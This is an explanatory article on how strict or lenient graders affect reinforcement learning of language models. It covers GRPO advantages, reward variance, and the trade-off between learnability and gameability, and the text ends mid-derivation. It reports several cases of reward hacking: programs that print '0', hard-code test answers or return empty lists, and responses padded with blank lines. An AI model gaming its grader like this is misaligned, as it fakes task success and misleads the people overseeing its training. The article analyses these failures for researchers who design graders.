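# Tightening a grader during training: learnability against gameability

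## What makes a grader lenient or strict

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader scores it, and training shifts the system toward outputs that score higher. The grader can be a suite of software tests, a program that compares an answer with an answer key, a distance threshold for a robot arm, or a second AI model that acts as a judge. Someone has to decide how much credit the grader gives an imperfect output. A strict grader that rewards only perfect outputs may give rewards so rarely that the system learns nothing, while a more lenient one may train the system to do something other than the task.

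A programming exercise shows both dangers. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that a language model wrote for the same problem, which was to replace each number in a grid of whole numbers with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. The first program multiplied everything into one enormous integer and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, but the approach was a dead end. The second was closer to a correct solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. Both programs earn zero if reward requires passing every test, so training treats them alike, whereas rewarding the share of tests passed favours the first program.

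A designer can compromise by starting with a lenient grader and tightening it as the system improves. Whether this works depends on how the system learns from rewards and on what the designer loosens.

### How reward becomes learning

Researchers call the system being trained the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Training aims to raise the policy's expected reward, which is the average reward over many problems and sampled outputs. In each round, the policy samples several outputs for a problem, the grader gives each one a reward, and an update to the policy's parameters makes some of those outputs more likely and others less likely. The next round uses the updated policy.

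For language models, a common way to compute the update is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of outputs for one problem (a rollout group) and compares them with one another. Output i, with reward rᵢ, receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the successful output gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, reports that such groups are common even when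 the grader makes no mistakes. GRPO learns about the task only through differences in reward within the group, so it reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), instead compares each output's reward with a predicted reward. It trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to make this prediction. Reinforcement learning researchers call this network the critic, a name that can confuse newcomers because it also suggests a model that judges answers. The critic only predicts the reward that the grader assigns. When Li and colleagues describe GRPO as "critic-free", they mean that it has no reward-predicting network, though it still needs a grader.

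### Strictness as an ordering

If two graders score the same task from 0 to 1, grader A is stricter than grader B when A gives no output more reward than B does and gives at least one output less. B is then more lenient. When both graders give only 0 or 1, this means that B accepts every output A accepts and at least one more.

OpenAI's *Graders*, a developer guide to a feature that the company is now retiring, describes three string checks. The strictest gives full reward only if the answer matches the reference exactly. A looser one gives full reward if the answer contains the reference anywhere, and the loosest does the same but ignores capitalization. If the reference is "Paris", the exact match rejects "The capital is Paris" and the other two accept it. The same is true of "Paris, Rome or Madrid", which is a good reason to be careful with the looser checks.

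This ordering leaves many pairs of graders unranked, because each may be more generous than the other on some outputs. It also doesn't rank graders by accuracy, which is agreement with the true grader. The true grader is the standard the designers care about, and it is often impractical to apply during training. An exact-match check that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" is stricter than the true grader, and this makes it less accurate.

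### Three forms of leniency

A strict grader usually gives an all-or-nothing reward of 1 if the output meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that many training systems reduce their rewards to 0 and 1 to make the grader harder to exploit. OpenAI instead advises developers to produce a smooth score rather than a pass or fail, so that small improvements show up in the reward. In the same list of tips, it also warns against shortcuts that earn high scores without skill. A designer can move away from all-or-nothing reward in three different ways.

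Partial credit gives an output that meets some of the requirements a reward between zero and the maximum. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) breaks a writing instruction into a checklist and averages the results, so a response that meets two of three requirements gets 2/3. That is more than a response that meets none would get, and meeting the third requirement would still raise the reward.

Shaped reward encourages steps that the designer believes lead toward the goal, whether or not the task requires them. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021) used shaped reward to train a simulated robot to stack objects. The robot earned reward for grasping the top object, then for lifting it, then for holding it over the bottom object, and finally for stacking it. The lifting reward rose steadily between heights of 5.5 and 10 centimetres. The designers rewarded holding an object in mid-air, which is not useful in itself,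 because a robot that moves at random almost never stacks anything. A standard learning algorithm failed on a similar task in *Learning by Playing* (2018) for the same reason.

A permissive test gives full reward to some outputs that fail the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case involving GenProg, a system that repairs software through simulated evolution. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had no numbers out of order.

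Permissive tests can also look reasonable. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Because these answers earned full credit, the models had no reason to improve on them, as they would have had with partial credit. By about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost every output in a group earned the same reward, and learning stalled below the level that the models reached with an exact grader.

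### False acceptance and false rejection

A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can be wrong in two directions. False acceptance rewards an output that fails the task, and false rejection withholds reward from an output that does it. (Most papers call these false positives and false negatives.) Gupta and Joshi write the two rates as

ρ⁺ = probability of acceptance, given that the output fails the task

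ρ⁻ = probability of rejection, given that the output is correct

Tightening a grader shrinks the set of outputs it accepts. On any fixed collection of outputs, tightening therefore cannot increase false acceptances or reduce false rejections. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which error the grader was making before.

The survey's figures suggest that leniency varies a lot by type of grader. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Making them stricter would mostly lead them to reject more correct answers. Test suites for software tend to be too lenient. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, the new tests caught errors that the original ones had missed. Measured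 pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is fully correct, fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

A grader's error rates also change during training, even if nobody changes the grader, because the policy's outputs change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a grader that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. It tracks the hacked share, the fraction of accepted outputs that fail the task. Average reward equals the overall acceptance rate, so it can rise while the hacked share rises too, and the reward curve alone doesn't show the increase in hacking.

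### Difficulty, random error and penalties

A hard task can be mistaken for a strict grader because both make reward rare. A block-stacking experiment in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) separates the two effects. The robot learned either from an all-or-nothing reward, which required every block to be within 5 centimetres of its target, or from a reward that rose with each block placed. In both cases, success meant having all the blocks in place. With four blocks, the robot succeeded 1% of the time after training on the all-or-nothing reward and 91% after training on the per-block reward, a difference caused by strictness. With the per-block reward, success fell to 49% for five blocks and 4% for six because the task was harder. The effect of strictness also depended on the training method. When some practice runs started partway through a demonstration,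 success with four blocks was 54% for the all-or-nothing reward and 73% for the per-block reward.

A stricter grader on the same problems may also make little difference. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared twelve pairs of training runs with the same small language model. In each pair, one run used the default grader and the other used a stricter one. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on average when measured with the default grader. The gap was 11 points when measured with the stricter grader, though chance could explain it. This gap came from two pairs in which the model trained with the default grader had drifted toward answers that the stricter grader rejects.

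A grader that flips some of its verdicts at random passes some wrong outputs and fails some correct ones, so it is neither stricter nor more lenient than an accurate grader. If the error rates depend only on whether the output is correct, a wrong output gets an average reward of ρ⁺, the false-positive rate, and a correct one gets 1 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. The gap between these averages shrinks from 1 to J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With both rates at 10%, J is 0.8, so the learning signal is weaker but still favors correct outputs.

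Policies often cope well with random grading errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% flipped. A policy cannot learn to trigger a random error, but it can learn to exploit a permissive test. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that accepted any output containing the word "python", right or wrong, and one of their models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, until its true accuracy was close to zero.

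Graders can also be inconsistent without being systematically too lenient or too strict. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same AI judge score the same groups of responses twice. GRPO calculates each response's advantage using the group's mean and standard deviation, so a changed score for one response altered the advantages of the whole group.

Large penalties do not make a grader strict. *ViRA* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantages stay the same if one adds a constant to all the rewards in a group or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Rewards of 1 for success and −10 for failure therefore train a policy exactly as 1 and 0 do, which is why the definition of strictness needs a common scale. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about 0/1 rewards, and notes that scale does matter in versions of GRPO that don't divide by the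 standard deviation.

Small penalties can have large effects for the same reason. If eleven outputs in a group of twelve receive the same reward and the twelfth receives slightly less, the twelfth gets an advantage of −3.32, no matter how small the difference. A plainly wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets only −1.

### A sorting task with ten tests

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts a list, and the grader has ten tests. A correct program passes all ten. A nearly correct program that mishandles one unusual kind of list passes nine. A program that ignores its input and always prints the same output passes two, because that output happens to be correct for two of the tests. A program that crashes passes none.

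When the policy tries to write a sorting program, the program is correct 2% of the time, nearly correct 10% of the time, and crashes the other 88%. The constant program takes no skill to write, so the policy could learn to write it every time.

Here is how three graders score the possibilities:

| Output | Tests passed | All-or-nothing | Pass rate | Accepts nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
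| Nearly correct program | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Constant program | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, on average | – | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The pass-rate grader gives partial credit, and the nine-or-more grader is a permissive test. Both are more lenient than the all-or-nothing grader, but neither is always stricter than the other. The pass-rate grader scores the constant program higher than the nine-or-more grader does, but scores the nearly correct program lower.

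The all-or-nothing grader rewards only the 2% of honest attempts that are fully correct, so a small group of attempts will usually contain no success. The nine-or-more grader accepts 12% of honest attempts. Its false acceptance rate is modest, at 10 of every 98 programs that fail the task, but its hacked share is high because 10 of every 12 programs it accepts are wrong.

The pass-rate grader gives an honest attempt an average reward of 0.11, less than the 0.2 that the constant program gets every time. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a constant program grouped with three programs that crash gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct program would get in its place.

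## Why a strict grader can leave nothing to learn from

A grader's learnability is the degree to which its rewards separate the outputs that the current policy produces, so it can change as the policy changes, even if the grader stays the same. In the sorting exercise, the all-or-nothing grader accepts 2% of honest attempts. The same grader would give a steady mix of successes and failures to a policy that already sorts correctly half the time, but almost all zeros to one that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts.

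### Groups with no differences

GRPO provides no training signal when the outputs in a group all fail or all pass, so a strict grader's usefulness depends on how often a group contains both passing and failing outputs.

Suppose that each output passes with probability p, independently of the others. All N outputs in a group pass with probability p^N, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The group therefore has mixed rewards with probability

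P(mixed) = 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With groups of 16 and a pass probability of 0.02, about 28% of groups have mixed rewards. At a pass probability of 0.001, about 1.6% do, so the policy has to produce roughly 1,000 outputs for each group that contains any learning signal. The nine-or-more grader from the sorting exercise, which accepts 12% of honest attempts, would give mixed rewards in 87% of groups.

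| Pass probability | Groups of 16 with mixed rewards | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 28% | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 87% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 28% | 0.02 |

The last row shows that a problem can also be too easy. A grader that accepts nearly everything leaves as little to compare as one that rejects nearly everything, which is why learning stalled under Egashira and colleagues' permissive arithmetic grader.

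Uniform groups are common in practice. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that the language model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. The paper estimated that 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64 would have no differences in reward. Drawing groups of eight and 16 directly from the recorded attempts gave shares within two percentage points of these estimates.

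Larger groups help as long as the pass probability isn't zero, but they take more compute. At a pass probability of 0.001, a group needs about 700 outputs to have an even chance of mixed rewards. Llama failed all 64 of its attempts on 4% of the Big-Math problems. If its true pass probability on some of these is zero, no group size will produce a signal.

PPO has a similar problem, although it doesn't compare outputs within a group. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026) explain in *MIRA* that when rewards are rare, the network that predicts them gives nearly the same prediction for every action early in training. The advantages are then close to zero or very noisy, even when the system is heading toward the goal.

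### Why the signal peaks at one half

Mixed groups also differ in how much they teach. Bay and Yearick prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a problem is the product of a direction and a size. The direction points from the failed outputs toward the successful ones. The size is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for k successes in a group of N is

σ = √(k(N − k)) / N

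With one success in 16, σ is 0.24. With eight successes it is 0.5, the highest possible value.

The corresponding quantity for the policy as a whole is the reward variance, which is the average squared gap between an output's reward and the policy's mean reward. With a 0/1 reward the mean is p. An output lands 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so the variance is

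p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)²

The last form shows that the variance peaks at p = ½. Learning comes from comparing successes with failures, and two independent outputs receive different rewards with probability 2p(1 − p). That is one pair in two when p is 0.5, but only about one in 500 when p is 0.001.

GRPO weakens this dependence by dividing by the standard deviation. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) notes that the size of an update then varies with √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), which gives very hard and very easy problems more weight. In an extremely large group, a problem with a pass probability of 0.001 would produce an update about 6% as large as one with a pass probability of 0.5, compared with 0.4% without the division. However, a group of 16 rarely contains a success on the harder problem, and without one there is no update. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the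 harder problem's average update at that group size is only about 0.8% as large as the other's, so the division recovers little of what is lost with a strict grader.

Groups are more likely to have mixed rewards when the pass probability is moderate. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that with groups of eight, at least 83.2% have mixed rewards when the pass probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. A designer can reach this range by loosening the grader or, without changing the grader, by choosing problems of middling difficulty for the current policy.

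### Accurate graders that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more accurate grader is not always a better teacher. The paper studies reward models, neural networks that developers train to score outputs the way people would. It measures accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true grader. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give almost the same reward to every output that the policy is likely to produce.

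Their first theorem sets a minimum training time. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum by a factor of ten. This applies to the true reward as well as the reward used in training. The bound is only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

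The theorem assumes a policy that converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps. Actual training estimates the gradient from a few samples, but the slowness the theorem describes would remain even if those estimates were exact.

A second theorem compares graders directly, under the stronger assumption that the policy is a table with a separate adjustable score for each possible output, so nothing it learns about one output carries over to another. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate grader takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward. Another grader ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but improves it quickly, because it gives one good output a much higher reward than everything else. A third theorem, under the same assumption,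 shows that the better of two graders for one starting policy can be the worse one for another, even when both policies start with the same true reward.

An all-or-nothing grader can match the true grader exactly and still leave the policy little to learn from. For example, if the policy passes 0.1% of the time, the reward variance is only about 0.001.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several graders. A separate reward model served as the true grader. Five of the training graders were reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly, with reward variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Another ranked every pair correctly but gave rewards that were close together, with a variance of 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly with this grader than with the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through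 the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. In longer runs this advantage could disappear, because the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect grader and sometimes fell.

These runs used RLOO, which compares outputs in a group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the rewards by a large number didn't change the pattern. They argue that when the variance is low, random noise can dominate an estimate from a few samples, and scaling up the rewards scales up the noise too. GRPO's division may not solve the problem for the same reason, and neither kind of rescaling helps when all the rewards in a group are equal.

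### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

If an inaccurate grader can teach faster than an accurate one, some grading errors must do less damage than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by their effect on how quickly the true reward rises. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of outputs, and like the earlier work it assumes exact gradients and tiny steps. Each output has a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training pushes an output's score at a rate equal to

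(probability of the output) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

plus any spillover from pushes on similar outputs. Leaving spillover aside for now, an output needs to be both fairly common and better than average to gain much from training.

Two kinds of error are therefore benign. If the grader misscores a wrong output but the reward is still below the policy's current average, the output usually won't become more likely. An error also has negligible effect if the policy almost never produces the output.

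Errors are harmful when they attract the policy to bad outputs. The familiar case is a grader that gives a bad output more reward than the best one. A less obvious case is a bad output that earns a middling reward and is more common than the right answer. Suppose that a policy gives the right answer 0.1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and spreads the remainder over a great many other wrong answers. The right answer earns 1 and the common wrong answer earns 0.5, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.101, so the two pushes are

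- right answer: 0.001 × (1 − 0.101) ≈ 0.0009
- common wrong answer: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.101) ≈ 0.08

The score of the wrong answer rises almost 90 times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the right answer becomes even rarer. Eventually nearly every output is the same wrong answer earning 0.5, so the rewards barely vary and learning stalls.

The beneficial errors are the reverse of this. If an output is half right and the policy produces it much more often than the right answer, giving it no reward is an error, but one that can speed up training by keeping the policy from settling on it. For a policy that starts out giving the half-right answer most of the time, Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as p, the initial probability of the right answer, shrinks. They show that training takes at least order p^(−14/13) when the half-right answer is rewarded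 and at most order p^(−1) when it is not. These powers alone differ by a factor of only about 1.7 when p is 0.001, so the proof guarantees a smaller saving than the long stalls in their simulations might suggest.

Rewarding a wrong answer can also help, but only if raising its score also raises the right answer's score. This can happen in the model because each output has a list of features, and a push on one output also moves the scores of outputs with overlapping features. Suppose, in the same example, that each unit of push on the common wrong answer raises the right answer's score by 1.2 units. The push of 0.08 then adds about 0.096 to the right answer's score, over 100 times what the right answer gains from its own push. Both answers become more common. Once the policy's average reward passes 0.5, the wrong answer's reward is below average and training starts to push its score down.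 This also pushes the right answer's score down, but by then the right answer is common enough for its own upward push to be larger.

Shang and colleagues prove that rewarding a wrong answer can help the policy learn the right one under demanding conditions. Pushing up either answer has to raise the right answer's score more than the wrong answer's. If the two answers' features overlap enough, refusing to reward the wrong answer can even stop the policy from ever mastering the right one. If the features are unrelated, rewarding the wrong answer delays learning the right one, as in the first version of the example. If they conflict, so that pushing up one answer lowers the other's score, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the right answer.

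A designer can't see this overlap in a test score. The first program in the grid exercise passed most of its tests but didn't lead to a solution.

Shang and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, by adding two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. One grader gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other rewarded only responses that met both. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both graders tended to work well. In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model quickly learned both requirements from partial credit even though all-or-nothing reward failed. A strict grader also helps only if the policy sometimes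 produces a fully correct output, so it would not help in cases such as a family of coding problems with a pass@128 of zero.

### Varied rewards without useful information

Denser rewards, meaning more frequent and more varied ones, don't always produce more learning, although much of the case for lenient graders rests on the idea that they do. In the example with the common wrong answer, giving that answer 0.5 instead of 0 raises the initial reward variance from 0.001 to about 0.04, but without spillover it makes the right answer harder to learn. Shang and colleagues find the same thing in their theorem, where the grader that leads to faster learning has the lower variance at the start.

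Reward variance is calculated from the grader's rewards alone, so it is the same whether the higher rewards go to the better outputs or the worse ones. For example, a grader that accepts every output with probability one half has a variance of 0.25, the maximum for a 0/1 reward. Practically every group of 16 outputs has mixed rewards, but the model can't learn anything from them because they don't depend on what the outputs contain.

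*Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes this precise for graders with random errors. The outcome depends on J, the grader's acceptance rate for correct outputs minus its rate for wrong ones. If J is positive, training drives out wrong outputs, and grading errors mainly slow this down. If J is zero, as with the coin-flipping grader, training has no tendency to improve or worsen the policy. If J is negative, training makes wrong outputs more common until they dominate.

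A reasonable design can produce negative values. Some developers who lack an answer key reward whichever answer the model gives most often. *TRUER* (2026) describes a group of 32 responses in which 18 share the same wrong answer, 10 are right, and four give other wrong answers. Majority voting rewards the 18. The rewards are split almost evenly, so their variance is near its maximum, but GRPO gives each of the 18 wrong responses an advantage of +0.88 and each right one −1.13. The wrong majority is then likely to grow in the next round.

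Luck causes a milder version of the problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO's advantages depend only on how many outputs in the group succeeded, so a response that reaches the right answer by chance counts as much as one that reasons its way there. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87. The largest advantages therefore come from the few mixed groups on problems the policy hardly ever solves, and some of those successes may be flukes.

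Theorems about denser rewards can also guarantee the size of an update without guaranteeing its direction. Nourzad and Joe-Wong's system adds a bonus to the advantage when the policy's actions resemble plans that a language model suggested or that worked earlier. They prove that this keeps the update from vanishing when the ordinary advantages are close to zero, but a bonus for useless actions could satisfy the theorem equally well. Their evidence that the bonus points in a useful direction comes from experiments. They gradually reduce the bonus to zero so that mistakes in the plans don't shape the final policy.

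Razin and colleagues compared several publicly available reward models. The one with the highest variance for every starting policy also produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

A lenient grader can still be informative enough. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on code with weak test suites that accepted too many programs but still favoured correct ones on average, so J was positive. As the theory predicts, the share of the reward that went to wrong programs stayed flat or drifted down. But close to half of the reward that the weak tests gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on particular tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance by analysing the code.

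## How a lenient grader rewards answers that do not do the task

A grader's gameability is the extent to which a policy can raise its reward without getting better at the task. Like learnability, it depends on the policy as well as the grader, because a shortcut raises reward most for a policy that would earn less by attempting the task. A grader can be both learnable and gameable. The pass-rate grader in the sorting exercise helps a beginner by scoring a nearly correct program above one that crashes, but it also scores the constant program above one that crashes.

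The main danger is a degenerate solution, behaviour that gets steady reward from the grader without doing the intended task. It can be stable, meaning small changes in behaviour lower the reward and training pushes the policy back. A better solution may exist, but the policy would have to get less reward for a while to reach it.

### The break-even point in the sorting exercise

Under the pass-rate grader, an honest attempt earns 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 on average, where the 0.09 comes from nearly correct programs. The constant program always earns 0.20.

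Suppose the policy gets better at writing correct programs while the rate of nearly correct ones stays at 10%. If c is the probability of a correct program, honest attempts pay better when

c + 0.09 > 0.20, or c > 0.11

The policy therefore has to become more than five times as good at the task before honest attempts earn more than the constant program.

The constant program is a stable state because making more honest attempts lowers the policy's average reward. A policy that writes the constant program 99% of the time and makes an honest attempt the other 1% has an average reward of 0.1991. If it makes honest attempts 2% of the time, the average falls to 0.1982. A correct program would score five times as much as the constant one, but the policy can only attempt one more often, and at its current level of skill an attempt scores 0.09 less on average than the constant program.

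Training would still reinforce a correct program if one appeared. At this mix, however, only about one output in 5,000 is a correct program, and 85% of groups of 16 produce no update because they contain only constant programs.

GRPO makes the trap harder to escape. When a group contains 15 constant programs and one honest attempt, the attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 if it beats the constant program and −3.87 if it does worse, regardless of the margin. Only the frequency of wins then matters, and honest attempts win 12% of the time. Training favours honest attempts in these groups only if they win more than half the time, which requires c to exceed 40%. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the break-even value of c at 11%.

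Small details of the tests can decide whether honest attempts or the constant output score higher. If the constant output were right for only one test, it would score 0.10, and honest attempts would already score slightly higher on average. If it were right for three, c would have to exceed 21% for honest attempts to score higher.

### Credit for programs that run

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to program in languages with little training data, such as Lua and Fortran. They normally used an all-or-nothing reward. In a side experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on Lua and added a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The table shows how often the trained models solved new programming problems from two collections.

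| Training reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With 0.2 credit, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With 0.2 credit, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

The Codeforces gap is large, but it comes from 105 problems and a single all-or-nothing run. The LiveCodeBench gap may be due to chance, since two other all-or-nothing runs scored 19.9% and 21.6% there.

During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward for correct programs. The models often called their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". The researchers also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests. Across the two schemes, the models learned tricks such as writing empty programs or hard-coding the answers to the public tests.

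A break-even calculation shows why printing "0" can pay. It earns 0.2 every time, while an honest attempt earns 1 if it is correct, 0.2 if it runs but gives the wrong output, and nothing if it crashes. If attempts are correct with probability c and crash with probability f, they pay better when

c + 0.2(1 − c − f) > 0.2, or c > f/4

On a problem that the policy can't solve, c is zero, so an honest attempt can never earn more than printing "0" and earns less if it ever crashes. Designers add partial credit for these same problems.

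The all-or-nothing reward was also more learnable than one might expect. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved the Fortran training problems in 0.09% of its attempts. Rewards were zero for the first several steps, but the success rate averaged 6.64% over the whole training run.

Shortcuts matter less when the policy is already strong. *X-Coder* (2026), which rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, reports a manual check of 700 outputs from the trained model. Sixty hard-coded sample answers, printed a constant or made some other degenerate guess, and 59 of those failed every hidden test, so the shortcuts added almost nothing to the model's score. Genuine attempts usually scored well, and 566 of the 700 outputs passed.

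The size of the credit matters too. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) score a program's function at 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs, and 0.6 if it prints anything. Passing tests earns the remaining 0.4. They wanted to help programs that compute a value but don't print it. However, a program that just prints "0" gets at least 60% of the score for function. Their pilot had only 20 problems per model, and only one program passed any tests, so it can't show whether the credit helped.

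### Credit for steps of reasoning

Partial credit can also work as intended. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one competition problem, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 (the answer is 117). A second language model checked each response for five steps of the solution, which earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A correct final answer earned 1.

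The model gave the correct answer in 3.9% of samples before training. All-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.2%, and the step reward raised it to 92.2%. The experiment used the same problem for training and testing, so it shows that a step reward can lead a model to an answer it rarely gave before, but not that the reward improves mathematical ability in general.

Clay and colleagues gave later steps more credit because equal credit might teach the model to stop early. The five steps are worth 0.6 in total. The first three would earn 0.36 if credit were equal, but they earn only 0.20 with the rising rewards, so the model loses more by stopping there. The grader also subtracted 0.3 from responses that repeated themselves without reaching the answer, since models tend to repeat early steps that earn credit.

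The step reward failed with another version of the same model, which the researchers had first trained to avoid the correct answer, 117. Its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most a response can earn without the correct answer. A response can earn that much either by completing all five steps or by answering 118, a near miss that comes from counting the pair (0, 0) twice. The researchers think the model relearned the intermediate steps, but the average reward is consistent with either. In both cases the model was stuck, because small changes could only lower its reward and it never answered 117, which was the only way to raise it.

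A simpler experiment in the same paper shows how partial credit can favour near misses. The task was to produce an exact movie quote, and one grader gave more reward to text that needed fewer single-character edits to match it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% exact matches and reached 49% with this grader, compared with 10% under all-or-nothing reward. But all-or-nothing reward worked better for a version of the model that already produced the quote 14% of the time. Clay and colleagues suspect that the edit-based grader gave too little extra reward for an exact match. One wrong letter in the 68-character quote lowers the reward by only about 1.5%.

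### Credit for length

Shaped reward can create degenerate solutions when the step it encourages is easy to fake. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained small models to answer questions about charts. Because longer reasoning usually helps, they gave extra reward to responses between 150 and 400 tokens long. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.)

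Some models padded their answers with blank lines or repeated steps. Padding is much easier to learn than longer reasoning, especially for small models that don't reliably write out their reasoning to begin with. Sinha and colleagues report that this kind of exploit usually appears early in training and can cause a sudden collapse from which the policy "never recovers".

The new grader differs from the old one in two ways. Responses earn half of the length reward from 100 tokens and all of it from 150, so that the models can lengthen their reasoning gradually. Responses with more than five newlines in a row earn no length reward. The new grader is therefore more lenient than the old one on a 120-token response but stricter on one padded with blank lines. The newline rule doesn't catch repeated steps. The paper doesn't test the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

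### How the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues analyse how the balance between correct and wrong outputs changes during training with a permissive test. They divide outputs into three groups: correct outputs (G), wrong outputs that the grader accepts, which they call hacks (H), and outputs that the grader rejects (N). If p_G and p_H are the probabilities of a correct output and a hack, the acceptance rate p and the hacked share q are

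p = p_G + p_H

q = p_H / p

The probability of a correct output is therefore p(1 − q), which can fall while the average reward rises. If acceptance rises from 50% to 52% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 34%, the probability of a correct output falls from 35% to about 34.3%. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because hacks make up a larger share of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained because the grader accepts more outputs overall.

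To find out when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues look at the policy's parameters. Let s_G be the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of p_G fastest, and define s_H and s_N in the same way for hacks and rejected outputs. Training follows the direction g that raises acceptance fastest. Correct outputs and hacks both contribute to it, in proportion to how common they are:

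g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H]

The three probabilities add up to 1, so raising acceptance means lowering rejection by the same amount, and g also equals −(1 − p)s_N. Combining the two expressions gives

g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)]

The hacked share grows when hacks gain probability proportionally faster than correct outputs do. The difference between their growth rates is the dot product of s_H − s_G with g, which measures how far the two directions agree:

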